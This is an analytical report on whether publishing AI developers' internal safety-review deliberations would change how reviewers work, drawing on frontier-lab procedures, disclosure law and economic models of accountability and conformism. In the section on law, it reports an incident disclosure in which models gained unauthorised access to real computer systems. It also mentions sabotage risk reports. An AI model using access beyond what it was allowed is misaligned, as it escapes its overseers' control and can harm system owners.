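# Does Publishing Safety Deliberations Change How Reviewers Deliberate?

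## How AI developers review safety and what they publish

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new model for dangers before releasing it. Staff and outside specialists check, for example, whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or work against the people supervising it. Reviewers inside the company weigh the results, and executives decide whether to keep training the model, use it internally or release it.

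The public learns about this process mainly from documents that the companies write for publication. A system card is a document a developer issues with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. An evaluation report, written by the developer or an outside evaluator, gives the method and results of particular safety tests. Reviewers deliberate between the tests and the decision, exchanging information, doubts and arguments. Their deliberation leaves review records, which include minutes, memos, comments on drafts, votes, dissents and chat messages. Developers publish very little of this material. Whether they should publish more depends partly on whether reviewers deliberate differently when they know outsiders will read their words.

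### One model's path at Anthropic

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are a single Anthropic model with two sets of safeguards, tighter for the general public (Fable) and looser for vetted users (Mythos). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair is dated 1 September. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house. Outside evaluators also tested several versions of the model, and their input informed the risk ratings and the launch decision.

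The biology tests did not settle whether the model had crossed CB-1, one of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk. A model crosses CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It crosses CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts that a well-funded team would need to build a novel one. On two long virology tasks relevant to CB-1, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 mark that Anthropic treats as notable. On a test of evading DNA-synthesis companies' screening, it met every criterion for only one pathogen in ten. Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model had crossed CB-1, and applied the protections it uses for models that have.

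For CB-2, the company relied more on people. Experts who had tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model rated its help on a scale of 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists judged it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for insight at the level of a world-leading expert. In a separate exercise on defending a crop against an engineered pathogen, graders could not reliably tell the work of plant-disease specialists from that of general microbiologists who had the model's help. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, but still applied the stricter biology safeguards to Fable 5.1.

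Readers of the card therefore know that three unnamed chemists disagreed about the model, but they cannot tell whether anyone at Anthropic saw the crop exercise as a reason to reach the opposite conclusion, or how colleagues responded if anyone did.

The rules for deciding are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. A member of staff called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model. Every three to six months Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, which covers its publicly deployed models and some internal ones together, and in which it must explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The policy sets out the making of that report in some detail:

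1. In-house specialists assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Colleagues comment on the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. Trusted outsiders usually comment too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report with the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and deployment.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to choose the directors.

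The board and the trust must themselves approve the report when a major argument for going ahead is that Anthropic adds relatively little to the danger from other companies' systems.

These documents reach different readers. At least 200 employees see the Risk Report without redactions, all staff with regular clearance see a lightly redacted version, and the public sees a version in which Anthropic discloses that each redaction exists. The internal feedback goes to the directors and trustees. It is the closest thing in the procedure to a written debate about the models, and the policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing it. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they like. Anthropic promises to investigate, document its findings and update the board every quarter. It "may" tell the public when it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk.

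Companies decide whether to use a model internally before they decide whether to release it, and they publish less about the earlier decision. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analysed publicly. Its next Risk Report must then discuss how it decided to use the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a report published under these rules in August 2026. In that report, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that it had no plans to ship and the eleven-month lapse in safeguards that the article's title refers to.

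These reviews have come to rely more on judgement and less on measurement. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out an earlier threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". When a score settles the question, there is little need to publish the discussion of it. As scores settle less, reviewers' discussions of them make up more of the safety case.

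### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI separates advising from deciding more sharply. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's top leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the outcome. OpenAI (2025) reported in an update on its voluntary commitments that this committee has had the authority to delay a major release until the company resolves the safety concerns.

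*From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) compares the frameworks of several developers and traces two internal documents at OpenAI. A capability report sets out whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and a safeguards report sets out how well the planned controls would hold and how much risk would remain. The Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, which leadership can reject. Leadership may also accept the risk. OpenAI undertakes to publish the scope of its tests, the results in the categories it tracks, its reasons for deploying the model and, for the more dangerous models, the safeguards it added. It keeps the right to summarise or redact. Samadi criticises the resulting system cards because "the reader may see the outcome without seeing the full evidentiary route". An outsider who reads only the reasons for a launch cannot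 tell whether leadership followed the advisory group or overruled it.

Google DeepMind has the most formal procedure of the three, by Samadi's account. After early-warning tests, the company assesses the risk before safeguards, applies safeguards, then assesses the remaining risk and decides whether to accept it. For a model that reaches a critical capability level, it also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for its intended use. It publishes model cards, its name for system cards, and separate reports under its framework. If a model poses a serious risk to the public that the company has not reduced, Google may share some of the information with government authorities or other organisations instead of publishing it.

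In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, OpenAI answered that external safety tests had finished after the model was in broad use inside the company. Any reviewers who commented before that internal launch did so without those results, and a system card written for the public release comes even later.

### Levels of disclosure

Institutions that make hard decisions in committee have found several stopping points between silence and full exposure.

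| Level | What an outsider learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision alone | The outcome | The verdict of a criminal jury in the United States |
| Reasons | The evidence and argument for the outcome, in the institution's single voice | An unsigned opinion of a court |
| Unattributed minutes | The arguments on each side, without names | The European Central Bank's accounts of its monetary policy meetings |
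| Attributed votes and dissents | Who disagreed, and usually why | The signed opinions of the US Supreme Court |
| Verbatim transcript | Every speaker's words | The Federal Reserve's transcripts of its interest-rate meetings |

The lower rows of the table add attribution, which means attaching a named person to a statement, vote or review. The publication lag, the time between a deliberation and the release of its record, is a separate choice. It is about four weeks for the European Central Bank's accounts and about five years for the Federal Reserve's transcripts. Speakers may worry less about a transcript that appears after they have left office than about minutes that appear next month.

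A notice that a model is available would give only the decision to release it. Leading developers usually also publish their reasons, in system cards. Anthropic's newest card shows both the value and the limits of publishing reasons. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor model on 9 November. Two days later, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the accompanying card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed CB-2, but wanted to know what higher score would have changed that conclusion.

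Mowshowitz objected to a different finding, that the model had not reached the threshold for automated research. One way to reach that threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. Days earlier, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate does not prove Anthropic wrong, because it measures the speed of research work rather than the speed of progress in the resulting models. But it does make the finding a close call, so one would expect informed colleagues to disagree about it, and minutes without names would show whether they did.

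Risk Reports sit at the same level as system cards but contain much more. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) broke its argument about sabotage by AI systems into numbered claims, so that a critic could say which one failed. The August report ran to 186 pages. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of the series but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing alarming things "that it did not have to disclose". Those were facts about models and safeguards, though, and the reasoning was presented as the company's. A report like this can be candid about the risks and still omit the reviewers' disagreements.

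Outside reviewers do publish signed disagreement. In February, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR had seen unpublished material and put its own name to the criticism. This resembles a published dissent, but METR has no vote, and its staff do not answer to Anthropic's chief executive, so an employee who wrote the same criticism would face a different sort of risk.

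The policy requires an outside review only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not judge its conclusion. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for an outside review, public or private. When Anthropic commissions a review under these rules, it asks for a written public report, and the reviewers may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information.

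Anthropic has come closest to attributing an internal review, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* of October 2025. Anthropic (2025) gave every redacted passage to METR and to an internal group, the Stress-Testing Team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. The report credits the internal review to two named people, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). This makes someone answerable for the quality of the review, but it does not record who argued what before a launch. As far as the public record shows, no leading developer routinely releases minutes, votes or transcripts from the meetings where it decides whether a model is safe enough, so the bottom three rows of the table have no regular counterpart in AI.

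### What the law requires

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that the largest developers be required to publish a safety framework and a system card summarising their tests, results and safeguards. It noted that such disclosures were still voluntary in July 2025 and that companies could withdraw them.

California has since made much of that proposal law. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the website TensorFeed. Large developers must publish a framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in it. They send summaries of the risks from using models internally only to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also receives their reports of critical safety incidents. Developers may redact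 trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish, but must keep the unredacted text for five years.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's design, requiring developers to publish a framework and report to a state office. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

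The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the safety chapter give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model the chapter covers, including a justification for going ahead with the model. They have to publish only summaries, and only to the extent needed to assess or reduce the risks.

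At the federal level, the United States has relied on voluntary commitments from developers. In July 2023, several leading developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the White House that their own staff and outsiders would test their models before release, and that they would report publicly on what the models could and could not do. They did not promise to publish reviewers' discussions of the test results.

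Developers have reorganised their safety documents around these rules. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the Californian and European regimes. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a counterpart, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies parts of its existing safety practice to the new legal requirements. It has chapters on model reporting, advice from outside experts and who is responsible for managing risk. The Californian, New York and European rules concern the assessment and its results, and none requires a company to publish its reviewers' comments, votes or dissents.

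Outsiders want that material most when something has gone wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, listed the questions that the company had not fully answered. One was whether anyone inside or outside Anthropic had warned it beforehand that such an incident could happen. If an employee did, the evidence would be in a review record.

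### What publication could change

If Anthropic began publishing the internal feedback on each Risk Report with reviewers' names, a reviewer might spend another evening on the virology scores before commenting. She might also drop a half-formed worry about the crop exercise because she could not yet defend it in public, or raise it with the Responsible Scaling Officer over lunch and leave it out of her written comments. Those comments might become more polished but less useful to a colleague who reads them a year later. The chief executive might still release the model on the same day with the same safeguards.

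Publication can thus change how much effort reviewers make, how candid they are, where they hold the real debate, what they write down, and what the company decides. These can change in different directions, and measuring one gives only weak evidence about the others. If a committee records fewer dissents after it opens its files, its members may have become afraid to dissent, they may have settled their differences before the meeting, or they may have prepared better and had less to disagree about. For AI developers, the question is which of these changes publication would cause, at what level of disclosure and how soon, and whether it would make decisions about models safer.

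## The case that publication makes reviewers work harder

A reviewer who expects outsiders to read her comments has more people to satisfy, so she may study the evidence more closely before writing. Economists call this the discipline effect, in which people prepare more and try harder when others observe them.

The English jurist Jeremy Bentham made a version of this argument in 1791, in the chapter *On Publicity* of his essay on the procedure of political assemblies, which he applied mainly to the British Parliament and the new National Assembly of France. He thought that people in power are constantly tempted to abuse or neglect it, so they need an equally constant reason to do their duty, and that public scrutiny was the best one available. He compared the public to a court whose punishments politicians cannot avoid. He also called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy" and thought that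 no regular government should rely on it.

John Stuart Mill extended the argument to ordinary voters in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He opposed the secret ballot because he regarded a vote as power over other people, which the voter holds in trust and should use as conscientiously as a juror reaches a verdict. He believed that people cast "dishonest or mean votes" more readily in secret.

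Mill also thought publicity was useful when the public could not judge the work, because a person who expects questions has to decide beforehand "what he shall say if called to account for his actions". This matters for AI safety, where few readers could say whether a given score on a virology task should worry anyone. Mill thought publicity most valuable to people who disagree with their audience, since it "obliges them to have sure ground of their own". On this account, a lone dissenter on a safety committee would prepare more carefully than anyone else.

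Mill made an exception to open voting for voters in the power of a landlord or employer. If they voted publicly, they would answer to that one person, whose interests might serve the community less well than their own. He believed such coercion was dying out in Britain. An employee who reviews her own company's product is still in a similar position, although her employer can already read what she writes internally. *Mill and the Secret Ballot* (2007) rejects his case for open voting, partly because voters and their representatives have different powers and responsibilities. That criticism applies less to publishing safety reviews, because reviewers, like representatives, use authority that others have given them.

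Bentham and Mill relied mostly on the fear of blame. The social scientist Jon Elster described another mechanism in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995). People negotiating in private can trade favours or make threats, but in public they have to present their proposals as good for everyone. The American constitutional convention of 1787 met in secret, and James Madison's notes contain both fine reasoning and hard bargaining. In the French assembly of 1789, which met in public, speakers argued "without exception in terms of the public interest". Many were insincere, and some voted against their convictions because they feared the crowd.

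Elster nevertheless thought the pretence could do some good. Damele's *Argumentation, negotiation and persuasion in constitution-making processes* quotes a later article by Elster, *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000), on how even selfish speakers may have to adopt "the language of impartial argument". Elster calls this effect the civilizing force of hypocrisy. Suppose a manager wants to release a model because a competitor is about to release one. If the minutes will be public, he has to argue that the safeguards are good enough. His colleagues can then ask him what "good enough" means, and quote his answer if the next model falls short of it. Elster recommended combining secret committees with public sessions of the full assembly, rather than opening every discussion.

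### Holmstrom's model of effort

These arguments leave open how much harder people would work and which people would respond most. The economist Bengt Holmstrom offered a way to answer both questions in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). Another economist, Eugene Fama, had argued that managers work hard even without bonuses because they care about their reputation among employers. Holmstrom built a model of this idea, which economists now call career concerns, and found that Fama was right only under narrow conditions.

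1. A manager has a fixed level of ability, which neither she nor her possible employers know exactly. They share an estimate of it. The letter h stands for the precision of that estimate, which is high if employers have already seen a lot of her work.
2. In each period, her output is the sum of her ability, her effort and luck. Employers see only the total. The symbol hε stands for how precisely they can observe her performance, and it is low when luck plays a large part.
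3. Employers pay her in advance, and they pay what they expect her to produce. Working harder today therefore cannot raise today's pay. It can raise later pay, by making her look more able.
4. When employers see her output, they subtract the effort they expected from her and revise their estimate of her ability. They give the new observation a weight of hε/(h + hε) and their old estimate the remaining weight.
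5. An extra unit of effort thus raises their estimate by hε/(h + hε) in the next period. As they see more of her work, that one observation counts for less. After s periods its weight has fallen to hε/(h + s·hε).
6. The manager cares less about rewards that are further away. She multiplies a reward s periods ahead by βˢ, where the discount factor β is a number between 0 and 1.

She keeps adding effort until one more unit would cost her as much as it brings in later pay:

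marginal cost of effort = Σ βˢ · hε/(h + s·hε), summed over s = 1, 2, 3, …

Holmstrom's printed formula starts the sum one period too early. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects the error, which does not affect the qualitative results.

Holmstrom compares the manager's situation to a rat race. Employers expect her effort and allow for it, so it doesn't fool them. She still has to make it, because if she did less, they would underestimate her ability.

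*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) applies the model to the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. It treats effort as the time members spend studying the economy between meetings, and publication as a rise in hε. The reward for effort may be a better job or the pleasure of being known as an expert, and either could motivate a safety reviewer.

Suppose β is 0.9 and publication raises hε from 0.5 to 2. For a newcomer with h = 1, the first term of the sum rises from 0.9 × 0.5/1.5 = 0.30 to 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.60. For a veteran with h = 10, it rises from 0.04 to 0.15. The table also includes someone whom outsiders hardly know, and gives the total over all future periods.

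| Reviewer | First term, before → after | All terms, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Almost unknown (h = 0.1) | 0.75 → 0.86 | 2.08 → 2.24 |
| Newcomer (h = 1) | 0.30 → 0.60 | 1.23 → 1.83 |
| Veteran (h = 10) | 0.04 → 0.15 | 0.32 → 0.80 |

Hansen and colleagues infer from the formula that publication should affect people most early in their careers. In the first term, the newcomer gains almost three times as much incentive as the veteran, but the almost unknown reviewer gains no more than the veteran. She was already trying hard, because outsiders have so little else to go on that they judge her by her latest work even when they see it poorly. A small improvement in visibility has less effect on better-known people only when h is greater than s·hε.

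The gap between newcomer and veteran also narrows over a long career. Over all future periods, the newcomer gains 0.60 and the veteran 0.48. A veteran's reputation changes slowly, so much of her reward comes late, and she will miss it if she is about to retire. The prediction that publication affects newcomers most is therefore safest when the veterans have few working years left.

Even in the model, reviewers can work too hard. One unit of effort adds one unit of output, so effort is efficient when its marginal cost is 1. On these invented numbers, the newcomer already works too hard before publication and works even harder after it, while publication brings the veteran closer to the efficient level. Safety work may be different, because people outside the company would bear much of the harm from a danger a reviewer missed. If so, an hour of checking is worth more to them than to the reviewer's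 employer, and the newcomer's extra hours may be well spent.

Holmstrom also considered a version in which ability changes over time. Employers then never finish learning about the manager, so she always has some incentive to work hard. AI safety may be closer to this version. Someone who judged the models of 2024 well has not yet shown that she can judge those of 2026, so even experienced reviewers may have to keep earning their reputations.

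Publication has this effect only if outsiders can tell who did the work. Minutes without names would do little to raise hε for any one reviewer. A publication lag weakens the incentive without eliminating it. If β is 0.9 a year, a five-year delay multiplies every term by 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Hansen and colleagues found signs that less experienced members at the Federal Reserve prepared more even with a lag of about five years.

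### When having to justify a judgement improves it

In Holmstrom's model, a manager who works harder always produces more, but a reviewer can think for longer and make worse judgements. Psychologists have studied this in research on accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs or actions to others.

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments and found that only some kinds of accountability led to more careful, self-critical thought. Such thought was most likely when people learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to answer to an audience whose views they did not know. It also helped if the audience was well informed, wanted accuracy, cared more about how people reached a judgement than about the result, and had a legitimate reason to ask.

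Tetlock's *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983) shows that it matters when people learn they will have to justify a judgment. Participants read the evidence in a murder case in different orders. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. The bias disappeared among participants who knew from the start that they would have to explain themselves. Telling people only after they had read the evidence did not remove it, presumably because they had already interpreted the later evidence in light of the earlier.

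In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping with Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people for their thoughts on controversial political questions. Participants who expected to justify themselves to someone whose views they didn't know considered more sides of each question. Those who knew the listener's politics tended to shift their stated opinions towards the listener's. Those who had committed themselves to a position before learning they would have to defend it thought up more arguments for it and became more rigid, which psychologists call defensive bolstering.

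Accountability can also encourage the wrong kind of care. In another 1989 paper, Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict students' grades from a mix of useful and irrelevant information. The irrelevant details influenced participants more when they had to justify their predictions. They were apparently trying to use everything they had, as people naturally do when someone may ask why they left something out. A safety reviewer with forty test results, of which perhaps five bear on the decision, could easily do the same.

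Later work complicates the advice to judge people by their process. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be held accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, or both over ten months. Forecasters accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for reasoning, and the difference grew with time. But accountability for reasoning made people better at sharing what they knew, and accountability for both gave some of each benefit.

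Unlike forecasters, safety reviewers often don't find out soon whether they were right. If a company releases a model with strict biology safeguards and nobody makes a weapon, the reviewer who wanted those safeguards may have prevented a disaster or been too cautious, so readers of the published deliberations would mostly have to judge her by her reasoning.

A published safety review could meet some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. A standing promise to publish would satisfy the one about timing, though a leak or a subpoena would not. Outside evaluators such as METR are informed readers who care about method, and evaluators, regulators, journalists and investors would not share a single opinion for the reviewer to please. But she would still know what her employer hoped to hear, and she might have spent months helping to build the model's safeguards before writing her comments. In that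 case, the research gives more reason to expect bolstering than fresh thought.

### Effort that readers can see

If publication makes reviewers work harder, a reviewer who knows from the start that informed outsiders will read her comments under her name should begin work earlier and read the raw results as well as the summary. If she doubts that the model is below the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, she should work out which result supports the doubt and what score would have removed it. She should also find more errors in the draft, which matters more than whether her comments get longer.

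The main weakness of the case is that outsiders would see what a reviewer wrote but little of what she did before writing it. Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom argued in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that when an employer rewards the tasks that are easy to measure, people neglect their other tasks. Publication could have the same effect on a safety review. The reviewer can make her comments look thorough by adding references, answering every likely objection and asking for one more table. But if she spends two days reading transcripts of the model's behaviour and finds nothing wrong, she may have only a sentence to show for it, the same as a colleague who read them for an hour.

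Holmstrom gives a more extreme example in his 1999 paper, in which students work hard for grades in a school that teaches them nothing useful. Employers may learn from their effort which students are able, but from society's point of view it is a waste. A published safety review would rarely be that useless, because some of the work that impresses readers also catches mistakes. But a reviewer with one free afternoon before the deadline may have to choose between rewriting her comments and rerunning a suspicious test, and if the test comes out as before, only the rewriting will impress outsiders.

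## The case that publication makes reviewers hold back

If a reviewer keeps a doubt to herself, her colleagues have to decide without hearing it, however hard she works. People who defend closed meetings usually have this loss in mind.

James Madison, at 79, defended the secrecy of the American constitutional convention to the historian Jared Sparks, who recorded the argument in his journal for April 1830. Madison said the delegates' opinions were varied and "at first so crude" that they needed long debate, and many delegates were changing their minds. If they had committed themselves publicly at the start, they would have felt obliged to hold their ground to stay consistent. In secret, "no man felt himself obliged to retain his opinions" once he had stopped believing them. Madison thought the convention would never have adopted a constitution if it had debated in public. He was also careful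 with his own notes, and told Sparks that nothing of his would be published until after his death.

Madison described much the same thing as the defensive bolstering in Tetlock's experiments. A safety reviewer who writes under her own name in March that a model falls short of CB-2 may find it hard to write in April that she misread the virology results.

The economist Andrea Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, quotes another delegate, George Mason, who called secrecy "a proper precaution" against mistakes and misrepresentations, because the finished constitution might look nothing like its first crude parts. Mason's worry about how outsiders would read the debate differs from Madison's, which was about how delegates would conduct it.

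Alan Greenspan (1993), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, applied Madison's argument to meetings on interest rates. Congress was considering a bill that would have made the Fed disclose more about these meetings. On 13 October he told a House committee that releasing a tape or transcript would make the meetings "nearly unproductive". He expected members to stop speaking candidly, trying out tentative ideas and mentioning options that might unsettle the markets. They would also be unable to discuss what foreign central banks and companies had told them in confidence. He thought a publication lag would weaken these effects but not remove them. He said members were already accountable because the Fed published each member's vote and the reasons for it.

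In other testimony that year, which Hansen and colleagues quote, Greenspan described members testing new ideas on one another and rejecting many of them. He said they could not do this if their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" would soon become public. He feared that the record would turn into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". An editor could address some of his worries by cutting confidential facts from a transcript before its release, but could not restore ideas that members had decided not to mention.

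American courts protect officials' advice for much the same reason. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court recognised a president's privilege to keep conversations with advisers confidential, although it ordered Richard Nixon to hand over the Watergate tapes. The Court wrote, in a passage that Prat quotes, that people who expect their remarks to be published "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances" and for their own interests, so that decisions suffer.

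The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request federal records but exempts much of the internal advice that comes before a decision. In March 2021 the Supreme Court ruled seven to two that two federal wildlife agencies could withhold draft opinions, as the Department of Justice describes in *The Supreme Court's Exemption 5 Ruling*. The legal news site SCOTUSblog, in *Court favors deliberative-process privilege protections over FOIA transparency goals*, explained that the need for candour in preliminary deliberations can outweigh the law's aim of openness. The exemption has limits. Six days earlier, a district court had refused to rule for one of the same agencies over records about the endangered Florida Key deer, even though the Sierra Club had conceded that the records were internal and came before the decision, according to the Department of Justice's *Sierra Club v. U.S. Fish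 & Wildlife Serv* (2021).

The people making these arguments mostly assert the harm without demonstrating it. In the Nixon case, the Supreme Court appealed to "human experience". Madison was recalling events from 43 years earlier, and a few days later he told Sparks how badly Alexander Hamilton had misremembered his own plan for the presidency. The French assembly of 1789 wrote a constitution in public, though it lasted less than a year. Greenspan was defending his institution against a bill that would also have widened government audits of it. But his prediction could be tested, and Meade and Stasavage later found that members voiced less disagreement with him after 1993.

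Economists have tried to work out when a sensible person would hold back, using career concerns, the idea Holmstrom used to explain effort. Their models identify the conditions in which to look for this harm, but do not prove that it is common.

### A reviewer with a warning sign

Suppose a new model has a 60% chance of being safe. Half of reviewers are skilled and always judge correctly. The other half are right only half the time, and no reviewer knows which kind she is. One reviewer sees a warning sign in the test results. She wants outsiders to think she is skilled, and they assume she reports what she sees.

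If able reviewers and the others each carry out 100 reviews of such models, the able reviewers see warnings in 40 cases, because 40% of the models are unsafe, and the others see warnings in 50. If they all report what they see, able reviewers give 40 of the 90 "unsafe" verdicts (44%) and 60 of the 110 "safe" verdicts (55%). A reviewer who sees a warning therefore looks more able if she hides it, provided outsiders see only her statement.

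Now suppose that outsiders also learn whether the model was safe. If her statement was wrong, they know she is not able. If it was right, they put the chance that she is able at 67%. Of the 90 warnings, 60 concern unsafe models, so hers has a two-in-three chance of being right. Reporting it gives her an expected reputation of 44% (two thirds of 67%), and hiding it gives her 22%.

| What outsiders see | She reports the warning | She says "safe" |
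|---|---|---|
| Her statement | 44% | 55% |
| Her statement and the truth | 44% on average | 22% on average |

On these numbers, honesty is the better choice for her if outsiders have at least a 31% chance of learning the truth. An honest warning is worth 44% to her whether or not they learn it, so her choice depends on how often the truth comes out after she has said "safe".

If the chance is lower, outsiders who understand her incentives will stop believing her. Everyone says "safe", so outsiders learn nothing about the model or the reviewer from the statement. Publication then makes the advice worse without helping anyone identify the better advisers.

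### Seeing the choice and seeing the result

Prat explains why the rows of that table differ. If outsiders learn only whether an expert's decision turned out well, she protects her reputation by trying to get it right, so she follows her evidence. If they can also see the decision, she may protect her reputation better by choosing what people expect an able expert to choose.

Knowing the result does not always solve this problem, as one of Prat's examples shows when applied to safety reviews. Suppose a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and half of all reviewers are able. Able reviewers always recognise a dangerous model but can only guess when the model is safe, while less able reviewers always guess. A reviewer's reputation, meaning the probability that she is able, starts at 50%. If the model is dangerous, warning about it raises her reputation to 67%, and calling it safe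 reduces it to zero. If the model is safe, her reputation stays at 50% whatever she says.

The reviewer can only lose by saying "safe", so she always issues a warning and is right half the time. If outsiders could see only whether she had been right, she would follow her evidence and be right five times in eight.

Publication could therefore make some reviewers too alarmist. This seems most likely on a company's fault-finding team, where people may admire whoever finds one that others missed. In the warning-sign example, reviewers lean towards "safe" because most models are safe and an able reviewer would usually say so. Which way a real reviewer leans will depend on what her readers see as a sign of skill.

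Prat found one hint of this behaviour in finance. In a 1992 study, Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny suggested that American pension funds had performed worse than mutual funds, even though professional investors watch pension managers closely and ask them to explain their strategies. They proposed that this monitoring might be part of the problem. The result fits Prat's model, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways too.

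### Warnings about rare disasters

Prat also considered cases where people see the outcome only some of the time. The more often they see it, the more of the expert's choices they can observe without pushing her to conform, because "conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure". He noticed that governments' rules on openness often follow this pattern. More than 30 countries with such rules allowed some secrecy while officials were still deciding. Sweden's rules, perhaps the strongest, gave citizens no right to information about a decision until officials had carried it out.

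An AI developer could copy the Swedish rule and publish its reviewers' comments after releasing the model, but the release would not show whether the model was safe. Suppose a reviewer thinks a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If three years pass without an attack, she may have been wrong, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. Colleagues who called the model safe have little to fear from having their comments published. Reviewers are most tempted to hold back where outcomes are hardest to see, and warnings about rare disasters are an extreme case.

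Reviewers have a further reason to hold back when unsafe models are rare. If we change the example so that a model has a 95% chance of being safe, a warning leaves outsiders only 9% confident that the reviewer is able, while "safe" leaves them 66% confident. Always learning whether the model was safe hardly helps, because the model still has an 86% chance of being safe after the reviewer sees a warning sign. She can expect a reputation of 9% if she reports the sign and 58% if she hides it.

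Her colleagues would still want to know about it, because the chance of danger has risen from 5% to 14%, which could easily justify another month of tests. Prat's model leaves out such cases by assuming that an expert's evidence is more likely to be right than wrong. In the example, a warning is more likely to be wrong than right when fewer than one model in four is unsafe. Below that rate, a public record of right and wrong calls discourages warnings even when everyone eventually learns the truth. A reviewer might do better to publish a probability, since nobody can fairly call her wrong for saying 14% about a model that turns out to be safe.

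### Disagreeing with whoever spoke first

The discussion so far has been about a single reviewer. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) studied managers who make the same decision one after another. They found that a manager could protect her reputation by copying the one before her and ignoring good evidence of her own.

Their explanation uses a model in which, as the survey *Learning from Experts* (2008) describes it, two able experts make identical observations, but the observations are unrelated if either expert is less able. Disagreement therefore suggests that at least one of them is less able. If both make the same mistake, observers can blame bad luck that would have fooled any able person, but an expert who disagrees and turns out to be wrong doesn't have that excuse.

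In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (2000), a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that managers may copy one another even if their evidence is independent. Scharfstein and Stein had believed that herding required able people to make some of the same mistakes. Their result depended on the assumption that what a manager sees tells her nothing about her own ability. When her evidence is equally reliable in good times and bad, that assumption holds only if good and bad times are exactly equally likely.

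In the warning-sign example, the model has a 60% chance of being safe. Suppose that outsiders will certainly learn the truth, and that a colleague has already said "safe" when the reviewer sees a warning sign. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, which leaves a 40% chance that the model is unsafe. Her expected reputation is 27% if she reports the warning and 40% if she agrees with her colleague, so she agrees, although she would have reported the warning if she had gone first.

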